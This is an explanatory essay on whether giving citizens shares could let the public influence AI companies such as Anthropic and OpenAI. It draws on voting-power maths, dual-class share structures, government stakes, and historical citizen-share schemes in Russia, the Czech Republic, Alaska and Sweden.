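Shares might let citizens influence what an AI company builds, because most shares carry a vote. How much influence citizens would have depends on which decisions shareholders make and who holds the other votes. A large enough income would let people turn down a bad job, but it wouldn't give them a say in what the company builds.

### What shareholders decide

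Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts the directors in charge of the business. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. They also vote on changes to the company's charter, on most mergers, and on whether to sell nearly all the company's assets or close it down. They don't vote on whether to train a larger model, when to release it, which requests it should refuse, or whether to sell it to an army.

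Shareholders can propose resolutions on how a company is run, but these are normally only advisory. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, asked Apple's shareholders to call for a report on the company's use of AI. About 37 per cent of the votes supported the proposal. Apple could have ignored it even if it had passed, although directors who defy a majority risk losing their seats at the next election.

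### Why small shareholders lose control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of America's biggest companies had largely stopped controlling them. They examined the 200 largest companies outside banking and concluded that managers with very little stock controlled 44 per cent of them, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. AT&T had more than half a million shareholders, and the largest owned less than 1 per cent of the company. Few of them went to the annual meeting. Most of those who voted signed a proxy, a form that lets someone else vote for them, and the managers chose who would receive the proxies, so the directors could in effect reappoint themselves.

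AT&T's small shareholders had little reason to resist. Suppose everyone in the United States held $125 of OpenAI stock, and better directors would raise its value by a tenth. Each person would gain $12.50 if those directors won, but their own vote would matter only if it decided the election. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, an evening spent studying the candidates brings an expected gain of about a tenth of a cent. An investor with $10 billion of the same stock stands to gain $1 billion and can afford to hire people to study the candidates.

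Some companies in the study did have a controlling owner, who often relied on what Berle and Means called a legal device. At the carmaker Dodge Brothers, most investors held shares without ordinary votes. The investment bank Dillon, Read controlled this $130 million company with just over half of the voting shares, an investment of less than $2.25 million.

### Measuring voting power

A person's percentage of the votes can be a misleading guide to their power. The American lawyer John Banzhaf showed this in a 1965 article that discussed Nassau County, near New York City, where six supervisors had a total of 115 votes. The three with the most votes had 31, 31 and 28. Any two of them made a majority, and no side could win without two of them, so the supervisor for North Hempstead, who had 21 votes, could never change a result.

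The Banzhaf power index counts how often each voter could change the result. Take every possible group of the other voters. A voter is decisive for a group that would lose without them and win with them. If s is the number of groups for which one voter is decisive, and S is the sum of these numbers for all voters, then:

voter's power = s ÷ S

Suppose every share in Tarn Compute now carries a vote. The founder holds 40 per cent, the town 25 per cent, a pension fund 20 per cent and a chipmaker 15 per cent. The founder needs one partner to win, and the other three can win without the founder only if they all agree. The founder is therefore decisive for six groups: each of the others alone, and each pair of them. The town is decisive for two groups: the founder alone, and the pension fund with the chipmaker. The pension fund and the chipmaker are also decisive for two groups each, so S is 12.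 The founder has half the power and the others have a sixth each, even though the town holds more shares than the pension fund or the chipmaker.

If the founder's holding rises to 50.1 per cent, the founder wins every vote with or without partners. The founder is then decisive for all eight possible groups of the other shareholders, including the empty group, and no other shareholder is ever decisive. The founder therefore has 100 per cent of the power, even though the others hold 49.9 per cent of the votes.

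A small stake can be powerful in a company without a dominant shareholder. For example, a public fund might hold 5 per cent of the votes while 95,000 people hold 0.001 per cent each. If those people vote independently and at random, their votes nearly cancel out, typically leaving a margin of about 0.3 per cent, so the fund almost always decides the outcome. Real shareholders vote less randomly, and this calculation leaves out persuasion. But it suggests that the same 5 per cent could carry a lot of voting power at one AI company and none at another that a single shareholder controls.

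### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before its IPO, divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Income right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9% together | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
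| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The final prospectus in November kept this arrangement. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), shareholders elect three of the seven directors in the general vote, and the trust elects the other four, one of whom needs an additional approval. The Class F share works like the legal device at Dodge Brothers, except that it carries no financial stake, while Dillon, Read had to invest a little money.

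Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in its IPO at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. Their votes have a Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, of zero. Anthropic warned them that they generally could not affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the company plans no dividend in the foreseeable future, so for now investors can make money mainly by selling their shares if the price has risen.

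Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Each founder therefore has a seventh of the power over general shareholder votes. The founders could keep this power even after giving away 98 per cent of their shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Selling more stock to the public doesn't weaken it either, because Class F keeps 50.1 per cent of the vote however many Class A shares exist.

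If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, the Class F share copies the Class A vote, so ordinary shareholders do get to decide. If 60 per cent of the Class A votes favour a merger, the founders' share splits its votes in the same ratio and the merger passes with 60 per cent overall. Such deadlocks will probably be rare, because the seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no. The founders would still have a large say in a deadlock, because they own about 240 million Class A shares each.

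The Class F share disappears after the company has gone 90 days with fewer than three of its seven founders still there, which could take decades. Class A holders would then elect three directors on their own, but the trust would still elect the other four, and its share does not expire.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and can serve any number of one-year terms. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, stresses that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence Anthropic's AI models mainly by picking directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

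Founder control is common among the companies a public fund would want to own. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of the companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 per cent of Meta's shares but has about 60 per cent of the votes.

### What a non-voting stake can still do

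The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are Class N, which carry no vote, so the fund could not vote them even if Anthropic did not own the fund. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when they are transferred to an unaffiliated buyer or recipient. If Anthropic gave the whole stake to an independent trust for citizens, the trust would probably gain hundreds of millions of votes, but those votes would have no power while the Class F share exists.

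A donor can also give away shares but keep the votes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the Anthropic shares that two charities own, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A public fund that accepted shares on such terms would own them but could not vote them.

Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic and hold Class N shares too, but they also supply it with computing capacity. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them rights that their shares do not, for example over when it can draw on their financing. Citizens with the same shares would have no such contract.

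Citizens who hold shares might be able to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce this duty if they together hold at least $2 million of its stock. About 10,000 people with $205 of stock each could meet that threshold, whether or not their shares carried votes. They would usually lose, because a court will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

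### OpenAI's foundation

Voting shares would not give the public much say at OpenAI either. When the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of the stock and special shares that let it appoint the company's directors. A government with 5 per cent of the stock, or even 40 per cent, could not appoint any directors unless the foundation gave up some of this power.

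OpenAI's history shows that even a board with the right to sack the chief executive may be unable to make the decision stick. The non-profit's board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board had all the formal power it needed, but the staff could have left for Microsoft and taken much of the company's value with them. A public fund with a majority of the votes might face the same threat.

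### Half the votes under Sanders's bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public to have enough power to slow AI down, according to his office. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis of the bill's text, confirms that companies would pay the levy in new shares of every class. They would also have to give the fund half of any shares they issue later, so nobody could dilute its stake. The bill would override company rules that require directors or shareholders to vote before such shares are issued.

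It's not obvious how a company could pay "in exact proportion", as the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires, when a class has only a single share. The most natural reading is that Anthropic would create a second Class F share and hand it to the fund. Anthropic's filing gives the 50.1 per cent to Class F as a whole, so the two shares would presumably have 25.05 per cent each. The fund would also hold half of the Class A votes:

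25.05% + 24.95% = 50%

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any resolution but would need at least one vote from somebody else to pass its own. If the other Class A holders all voted together, the fund would have 60 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index, the founders' share 20 per cent and the other Class A holders 20 per cent. In practice the fund would be stronger, because many small shareholders don't vote. If 30 per cent of the other Class A votes went unused, the fund would cast 54 per cent of the votes.

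The fund could therefore probably elect the three directors chosen by general vote, but not the other four. If the fund held a second Class T share, it and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have equal votes on those four seats. If they disagreed, neither could elect anyone, and under Delaware law the sitting directors would normally stay in office. A court could appoint a custodian to end a lasting deadlock.

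The bill also lets the fund's commission name its own representatives to each company's board, and Sanders promised them equal representation. At Anthropic this might mean seven government directors and seven others. A tied board can't approve anything new, so the government's directors could block a merger or a very large contract for more chips. But managers could still do whatever the board has already authorised, which at an AI company normally includes training and releasing models. To slow AI down, the government's directors would have to win over at least one of the others.

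Some companies also have rules for breaking ties. Before Anthropic's IPO, its chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under such a rule, government directors with half the seats could not block a decision that the chief executive supported.

Founders might also use contracts to keep their power before the levy took effect. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to sign a contract that requires a particular shareholder's consent to certain decisions. A levy that gave the public half the stock would leave such a contract in force. The bill would need to close this gap for the fund's votes to count for much.

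American Action Forum objects instead that the government would have too much influence. The government's representatives on a company's board would have to promote aims such as worker welfare and public safety even when this hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Other directors might go along with them for fear of retribution. Representatives with the same instructions would also sit on the boards of rival companies, which could lead the rivals to stop competing. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

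The concern about competition is reasonable, but American Action Forum goes too far in describing common ownership of rivals as generally illegal. Index funds own shares in nearly every large listed company. The Clayton Act, an American competition law, does restrict one person from serving as a director of two competitors. Some coordination between rivals would help people who want AI development to slow down, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers. A law that applied to every company would achieve this coordination more openly.

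### Intel and US Steel

*Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the federal government has stakes in 20 private companies. These stakes include ordinary shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), and golden shares, which let the holder veto particular decisions. Two deals from 2025 gave the government almost opposite rights.

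In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake paid for with $8.9 billion in grants. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 per cent, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. The government gains if Intel's share price rises, but it has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions.

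This promise to vote with the board strengthens Intel's directors against other shareholders. If 9.9 per cent of the votes always go to the board, a shareholder who wants to replace it needs about 55.5 per cent of the remaining votes instead of 50 per cent. A "passive" public stake in an AI company could likewise make the people in charge harder to remove.

The US Steel deal came two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. As a condition of approving the sale, the government received one golden share. The share pays no dividend, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut its promised investment or close certain plants. The president can also appoint one director. The terms give these powers to Trump by name while he is president and to government departments afterwards.

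The government used its leverage within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after the Commerce Secretary objected. A government that wants influence over OpenAI would therefore probably get more from one well-written golden share than from $42.6 billion of ordinary stock. The share could require the company to get the government's consent before weakening its safety testing, moving abroad or merging with a rival.

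A golden share covers only decisions listed in advance. Listing them is easier for a steelmaker, whose plants have been in the same towns for decades, than for an AI company, whose most important decision in three years may concern a product that doesn't exist yet. A golden share also brings citizens no income. The US Steel share gives a say to the president, who may use it for purposes that most citizens dislike.

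### Letting citizens vote the shares

With pass-through voting, citizens could decide how their fund votes. Large investment firms have tried it with their customers. BlackRock started in 2022 with pension funds and other institutions, and by the end of 2023 clients with roughly a quarter of the eligible money had taken up the offer. Ordinary savers have shown much less interest. In 2025 Vanguard offered nearly 4 million investors a choice of voting policies, and about 82,000 of them, or 2 per cent, chose one. They only had to pick a general policy, such as always supporting the company's board.

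Turnout is higher among people who own shares directly, but still low. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found in a 2022 study of American voting records that individual investors voted about 32 per cent of their shares, compared with about 80 per cent for all shareholders. People with larger holdings were more likely to vote. Most citizens would have very small holdings in a public fund, so their turnout would probably be closer to Vanguard's figure.

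People might take more interest in AI than in an index fund, because they use it every day and many worry about it, but Facebook's experience is discouraging. In 2012 it let its users, then about a billion people, vote on changes to its policies, including a plan to abolish such votes. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent took part. About 670,000 people voted, less than 0.1 per cent of users, and Facebook made the changes even though 88 per cent of those voters opposed them.

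If turnout were low, a public fund would have to decide what to do with the votes of people who gave no instructions. Suppose Sanders's fund held half the votes at every large AI company and 2 per cent of Americans gave instructions. If the fund voted only their portion of the shares, it would cast 1 per cent of each company's votes and the founders would win easily. The fund could instead apply the instructions it received to all its shares, as Anthropic's Class F share does in a deadlock. The 2 per cent who gave instructions, about 6.8 million people, would then direct half the votes at every large AI company. Unions, churches and the AI companies themselves would have a strong reason to get their supporters to take part.

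### Citizens' assemblies and elected trustees

A citizens' assembly avoids the turnout problem by giving a few people a reason to pay attention. Organisers choose perhaps 150 people by lot so that they resemble the population, pay them for their time, and let them question experts before deciding. Each member has one vote in 150 instead of one in hundreds of millions. Oliver Hart, Hélène Landemore and Luigi Zingales proposed in 2024 that investment funds use assemblies of randomly chosen investors to guide how the funds vote. A public fund could do the same with randomly chosen citizens.

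Some evidence suggests that an assembly can stand in for the public on a hard question. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, and they recommended ending it. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66 per cent of voters agreed. A random panel is also fairly reliable when public opinion is clear. If 60 per cent of the public would support a resolution after studying it, a panel of 150 has a 99 per cent chance of producing a majority for it. If only 52 per cent would, the chance falls to about two in three, so a panel is a poor way to settle close questions.

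Whoever chooses the experts and writes the questions can steer a citizens' assembly, and AI companies employ many of the best-informed experts. Members may also need confidential information, for example about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, and a company would be reluctant to share this with 150 people who could leak it or trade on it. The public can't vote out an assembly that chooses badly, because it disbands after making its decision.

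Elected trustees could sign confidentiality agreements, build up knowledge over several years and be voted out if people disliked their record. British law requires most workplace pension schemes to let members nominate at least a third of the trustees. But few people would follow an election for AI trustees closely, so candidates backed by a party or a rich company would have an advantage. An assembly could perhaps set the fund's general voting policy every few years, and elected trustees could apply it to particular votes.

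None of these methods gives citizens power over Anthropic as long as their shares belong to the 49.9 per cent. Citizens would have more influence if an assembly could fill one of the five seats on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees choose most of the board by majority vote, so each holds a fifth of that power. One seat would give the public more formal power than all the shares that investors bought for $93.5 billion, and it would take nothing from the other shareholders. The citizens' trustee could still lose every vote four to one, and the founders and employees might overrule the trust.

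## What happened when countries gave every citizen shares?

In the early 1990s Russia and the Czech Republic offered nearly everyone shares in state-owned industry, but within a few years a small number of managers, funds and tycoons controlled most of the big companies. In 1971 the United States gave Alaska Natives corporate shares that they could not sell, and Alaska Natives still control those corporations. Sweden's trade unions proposed funds that would gradually acquire a majority of every large company, but Sweden adopted only a weak version, which lasted less than ten years. Anyone designing a citizen equity plan has to decide whether people may sell their stakes.

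### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian could pick up a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles, then about five US cents. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) report in *Privatizing Russia* that people had collected almost 97 per cent of the 150 million vouchers by the end of January 1993. Holders could exchange a voucher for shares at a company's auction, put it into an investment fund, or sell it for cash.

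The vouchers could buy only a minority of each company, because employees got their shares first. In 78 per cent of companies, the staff chose an option that let workers and managers together buy 51 per cent of the shares, with full voting rights, at a price that inflation had made very low. The average company then sold about 22 per cent of its shares for vouchers, and the state kept most of the rest. Boycko and colleagues, who took part in the reforms, argue that parliament would have blocked the programme without these concessions.

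Pollsters questioned 1,201 Russians shortly before the vouchers expired in June 1994. According to The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*, 30 per cent had sold their voucher, which by then was worth about as much as a meal at Pizza Hut. Another 28 per cent had put it into a fund, and 18 per cent had bought shares directly, more than half of them in the company where they worked. The remaining 24 per cent had given it away or planned to do nothing with it.

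Vouchers were cheap because the shares they bought were cheap. At the auction prices of early 1993, all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees and a lot of land in Moscow, was worth $16 million. Manufacturing companies were worth about $100 per employee in Russia and $100,000 in the United States.

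Boycko and colleagues thought Russia's poverty explained only a small part of this gap. Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones, so they would have expected Russian companies to be worth about a tenth as much per employee, not a thousandth. They concluded that investors expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 per cent of the companies' value before outside shareholders got anything. By that reasoning, a voucher that sold for $10 would have been worth perhaps $1,000 if its holder could have counted on a fair share of the profits. It was therefore reasonable to sell early, since few companies expected to pay dividends soon.

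Russia had about 40 million shareholders by the end of 1994, according to Radygin's *Residual Divestiture Following Mass Privatization* (1996). In the average company in spring 1994, employees and managers held 60 to 65 per cent of the shares and outsiders only about 20 per cent. So employees and managers would have outvoted the general public at most companies even if nobody had sold a voucher.

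Ordinary workers often had enough votes to replace their managers, but they tended to support them. In one early survey that Boycko and colleagues cite, insiders owned an average of 70 per cent of their company, including only 17 per cent held by managers. Some workers let the managers vote their shares through formal trusts, and others sold their shares to them. Voting against the managers was risky because workers relied on them for their jobs, and often for a kindergarten or a clinic.

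Investment funds were not much of a check either. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 voucher funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and found that the funds had relatively little influence on how the companies were run.

Many of the tycoons known as oligarchs got their best-known companies through bank loans to the government. In 1995 the government needed cash and borrowed it from a few banks, using its remaining shares in oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks then sold the shares, mostly to their own affiliates. Menatep, a bank run by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, got 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million, which valued the whole company at about $350 million. By the summer of 1997 its stock market value was about $6 billion. Since the state was the seller, a rule against citizens selling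 their shares would not have prevented these sales.

### Czech investment funds

The Czech government charged 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages, for a book of 1,000 points that people could exchange for shares. Hanousek and Kroch (1995), in *The Two Waves of Voucher Privatization in the Czech Republic*, report that almost six million people took part in the first wave in 1992 and more than six million in the second, which ended in 1994. The shares on offer in the first wave had a book value of about 35,000 crowns per participant.

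The government set a price in points for each company, and people bid for the number of shares they wanted. If bids exceeded the supply, the government usually accepted none of them and raised the price for the next round. Otherwise, all bidders got their shares. The first wave took five rounds and covered nearly 1,000 Czech companies, far more than most people had time to study.

Most people therefore let a fund choose for them. According to Svejnar and Singer, citizens gave 72 per cent of their points in the first wave to investment funds, and the 13 largest funds received 56 per cent of those. Those 13 funds thus controlled about 40 per cent of all the points. One of the most successful, Harvard Capital & Consulting, had no connection with Harvard University. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised to pay people at least ten times the price of their voucher book if they wanted to leave after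 a year and a day.

Reformers hoped that the funds would make companies more efficient, but the funds' managers had little reason to try. Ellerman, in *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, gives an example. A fund owns 30 per cent of a company, and the firm that manages the fund earns a yearly fee of 3 per cent of the fund's value. If the manager does the hard work of making the company worth $100 more, the fee rises by:

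$100 × 0.30 × 0.03 = $0.90

The same sum shows why stealing was attractive. A manager who moved $100 from the company to their own business would lose 90 cents in fees and gain $100. Czechs called this "tunnelling". For example, the company might sell its products cheaply to the manager's business or buy supplies from it at inflated prices. A Czech court eventually sentenced Kožený, who had moved to the Bahamas, to ten years in prison for defrauding his funds' shareholders.

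The citizens who owned the funds were as scattered as AT&T's shareholders had been in 1932, so they could rarely replace a manager. Ellerman points out that the funds recreated the problem they were meant to solve, since someone now had to supervise the funds themselves.

In 1995 and 1996 the funds and other investors swapped large blocks of shares, often outside the stock exchange, until most companies had a dominant owner. Kočenda finds in *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* that ownership was already quite concentrated in 1996 and became more so by 1999. Yet many ordinary Czechs had kept their shares, and 53 per cent of participants had sold none, according to the survey table *Participation in Voucher Privatization*. They lost influence because other shareholders combined holdings, or because a fund manager had held the votes from the start.

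The new owners did little to improve the companies either. In *Corporate ownership, control and performance in firms after privatization*, Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar (2007) studied company results from 1996 to 1999 and tried to correct for the possibility that some kinds of owner had picked better companies. Companies under many kinds of private owner performed no better than those under the state. Sales grew fastest under foreign industrial companies that held a majority of the shares and brought in money and experienced managers.

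Bena and Hanousek, in *Rent Extraction by Large Shareholders*, found that Czech companies with a majority owner paid low dividends, but paid more if another shareholder also had a significant stake. Czech law let anyone with 10 per cent of a company's shares call a shareholders' meeting and delay its decisions in court. A public fund with a minority stake in an AI company might similarly protect people's dividends, even if it could never win a vote.

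### How much was the law to blame?

Russia's output fell by roughly 40 per cent during the 1990s, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 alone, which is a good reason not to blame everything on vouchers. People who needed food would have sold almost any asset, and the courts were too weak to stop managers from stealing from their companies.

Much of the theft had also begun before privatisation. A World Bank volume on the programme describes how managers of state companies were already diverting profits and assets into their own businesses. In *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (The Moscow Times, 2010), a former government adviser uses this to defend vouchers, arguing that Russia had to act before the managers destroyed the companies. Ordinary Russians might have received even less without vouchers.

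In the Czech Republic, fund managers looted companies even though the economy did not collapse. Output fell by about 13 per cent after 1989 and was growing again by 1994. Economic collapse is therefore a better explanation for why Russians sold so cheaply than for the looting.

Weak law is a more convincing explanation. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but by the time of *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they had come to think that it leads to massive self-dealing, in which the people who control a company enrich themselves at its expense, unless a country already has good ways to prevent it. The Czechs had no independent securities regulator until 1998. Poland had set up a strict one in 1991, and the economists Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer argued in 2001 that this was an important reason Poland's stock market did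 much better.

The way the two countries distributed the shares made things worse, though. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, partly blame Russia's decision to give so many shares to insiders. Hanousek and colleagues cite a study of Czech companies, all under the same courts, which found that those privatised through vouchers did worse than those sold for cash. This isn't conclusive, because cash buyers may have chosen the better companies.

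Bad law seems to explain most of citizens' lost income but much less of their lost control. An American court would probably stop the head of a public fund from selling an AI company's chips cheaply to their own business. But it would have no reason to object when employees vote with their managers, or when fund managers vote for inattentive savers. Anthropic's founders hold their 50.1 per cent of the vote legally. Better courts than Russia's would therefore make a citizen's stake worth more without giving the citizen much more influence.

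### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples by creating corporations for them. It gave these corporations about 44 million acres, or 12 per cent of the state, and $962.5 million. Roughly 80,000 people qualified for shares. Most received 100 shares in one of 12 regional corporations and another 100 in one of more than 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for people who lived outside Alaska, got money but no land. These corporations are separate from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money.

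The shares carried votes, but the law banned selling them for 20 years. As the end of the ban approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress changed the law in early 1988 so that the ban would normally continue unless holders of a majority of a corporation's voting shares voted to end it. No regional corporation has ended it. Shareholders can leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives, and creditors generally can't seize them. A non-Native who inherits shares can receive dividends but normally can't vote.

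These votes have sometimes decided important questions. The Pedro Bay Corporation, a small village corporation in south-west Alaska, owns land on the preferred route for a road to the proposed Pebble copper and gold mine. In 2021 its shareholders voted, with about 90 per cent of votes cast in favour, to sell conservation rights over more than 44,000 acres, which would keep the road off that land. It probably helped that the shareholders were few and had a strong interest in what happened to the land. Millions of Americans with a tiny stake in OpenAI would find it much harder to act together.

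The income was very uneven. The economist Steve Colt calculated that by 1993 the regional corporations had together lost about 80 per cent of their original cash in the businesses they ran. The one for the Bering Strait region filed for bankruptcy protection in 1986. But Cook Inlet Region, the corporation for the Anchorage area, made a successful investment in mobile phones and then paid a special dividend of $500 per share in 2000, or $50,000 to someone with 100 shares.

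Congress had expected some regions to earn more than others, so it required each regional corporation to put 70 per cent of its income from timber and minerals into a pool, which all 12 corporations divide according to how many shareholders each had at the time of the settlement. If a corporation with a tenth of those shareholders earns $100 million from a mine, it keeps $30 million and gets back a tenth of the other $70 million, for a total of $37 million. But the rule doesn't cover other kinds of business, so Cook Inlet could keep its mobile phone profits.

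The ban on selling made this inequality harder to escape. Shareholders in the Bering Strait corporation couldn't swap some of their stock for Cook Inlet's, even if they expected their own corporation to fail. People with AI shares they couldn't sell would run the same risk if all the shares were in one company. A fund that owned shares in many companies would avoid this, and it could trade them even if citizens couldn't sell their claims on the fund.

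Congress gave shares only to people who were alive on 18 December 1971. Anyone born later could get shares only through a gift or an inheritance, so siblings born a few years apart could have different rights. Since 1988 shareholders have been able to vote to issue free shares to younger people, which can be set to expire when the holder dies. About half of the regional corporations have done so. One of them, Arctic Slope, started with fewer than 4,000 shareholders and now has more than 13,000.

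Admitting new shareholders reduces the dividends of older ones. If a corporation with 10,000 equal shareholders admits 5,000 more on the same terms, each existing shareholder's dividend falls by a third. To their credit, many older shareholders voted for it anyway, but it would be wiser for a national plan to give shares to each new generation automatically than to rely on the generosity of the previous one.

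### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main trade union confederation, wanted workers to own companies collectively. The unions tried to get the same pay for the same work at every company, which meant holding wages down at the most profitable ones. This made pay more equal but left extra profits for those companies' shareholders. In 1975 Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits each year to union-controlled funds. The funds would keep the shares permanently and use the dividends to buy more shares and educate workers, so individual workers would receive no shares or dividends.

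If a company's yearly profit equals 10 per cent of its value, a fifth of that profit buys 2 per cent of new shares a year. The original owners' part of the company after n years is then:

1 ÷ 1.02ⁿ

This falls to half after 35 years. If profits are 20 per cent of the company's value, it takes only 18 years.

Altman's yearly levy of 2.5 per cent in shares would usually have been faster than Meidner's plan, since it would take a majority of a company's shares in 28 years whatever its profits. Meidner's plan would be faster only for the few companies with yearly profits above about an eighth of their value. Altman's plan sounds much less radical because individual citizens would get the shares and could sell them to investors. Meidner's funds were meant to keep their shares permanently, and the unions would eventually have been able to choose the directors of most large Swedish companies.

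Swedish business owners understood this and had years to organise against it. The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, lost power in 1976 and regained it in 1982. In October 1983 about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against the funds. Even the Social Democratic finance minister disliked them. When parliament debated the law that December, a photographer caught him writing a very rude rhyme about the funds.

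The law parliament passed gave the unions little of what Meidner wanted. It created five regional funds and paid for them with a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. Companies paid in cash, which the funds used to buy shares on the stock market, so existing owners could decide whether to sell. No fund could hold more than 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, which limited the five together to 40 per cent. The funds stopped receiving new money after 1990, when they owned only a few per cent of the Swedish stock market. They had to pay a return to the public pension system, and workers got no separate payment.

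A centre-right government abolished the funds in 1992 and gave much of the money to foundations for scientific research. This was fairly easy because no citizen had an account to lose. Abolishing Alaska's Native corporations would mean taking shares away from many thousands of people who think of them as their own. But Meidner would have objected that individual shares encourage people to think like investors, and that workers need to act together to control a company.

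### Roemer's coupon economy

In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist and political philosopher John Roemer proposed giving every citizen an equal number of coupons on reaching adulthood. People could use them to buy shares in large companies, usually through mutual funds, and would receive the dividends in ordinary money. They could exchange shares for coupons, but could never sell either for cash. At death, their holdings would return to the state, which would give coupons to the next generation.

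Shares would still have prices, but in coupons. If investors expected a company to do badly, they would sell its shares, and the falling price would warn the banks that lent to it. A skilful investor could end up with more coupons than others, but a billionaire couldn't buy other people's coupons with money.

Roemer wanted equality partly for the sake of income and partly because he thought rich shareholders benefit too much when companies do harm. Suppose an AI company could make an extra $10 billion by releasing a model that helps criminals, and the resulting fraud would cost each of America's 342 million residents $50. If everyone owned an equal part of the company, each person would gain $29 and lose $50, so they would want the company to hold the model back. Someone who owned 1 per cent would gain $100 million and lose the same $50. If people could sell their shares for cash, large shareholders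 like this would end up with more and more of the votes.

According to this argument, people have a reason to stop their neighbours from selling in order to protect themselves as well as the neighbours. One person's sale hardly matters, but if millions sell, everyone has to live with the new owners' decisions.

The ban would still be hard on some of the poorest people. Someone with a claim to $1,023 a year from Sanders's fund might owe $10,000 on a credit card at 25 per cent interest, which costs $2,500 a year. If they could sell the claim for $10,000, about half its value on paper, and pay off the card, they would be almost $1,500 a year better off. Richer people would seldom need to sell, so they would barely notice the ban.

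One reply is that people often have to sell at the worst time. In a crisis, many need cash at once and few have any to spend, so those who do can buy the shares very cheaply, as happened in Russia. Restrictions on valuable rights are also common. Americans can't sell their future Social Security pensions, for example, and few consider this outrageous. But it seems better to let people withdraw a limited amount in an emergency, as many retirement accounts do, than to ban withdrawals entirely.

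Some people would get around the ban. An investor could secretly pay a shareholder for a promise of all future dividends. Older people might move their coupons into companies that sell off their factories and pay out the proceeds, because they would rather have cash than leave the shares to the state. Roemer's plan would need regulators to prevent this, and they would have to distinguish a company being plundered from one closing a factory for good reasons.

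Company finance is a bigger difficulty. A company in Roemer's economy can't raise money by selling shares to private investors, so it has to borrow from banks or exchange coupons for investment money from the state, which gives officials a lot of influence over which companies grow. The Czech evidence is discouraging, since the owners who helped companies most were foreign businesses that brought in new capital and expertise. Vouchers brought in neither, and Ellerman points out that exchanging them for shares moved no savings into investment.

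This objection is weaker for older companies. Ellerman cites figures showing that between 1970 and 1989, American companies as a whole spent more on buying back shares than they raised by issuing them. They paid for their investment mainly out of their own profits. The leading AI companies, however, depend on huge sums from investors. Under Roemer's rules, they would have had to ask banks or the government for most of that money.

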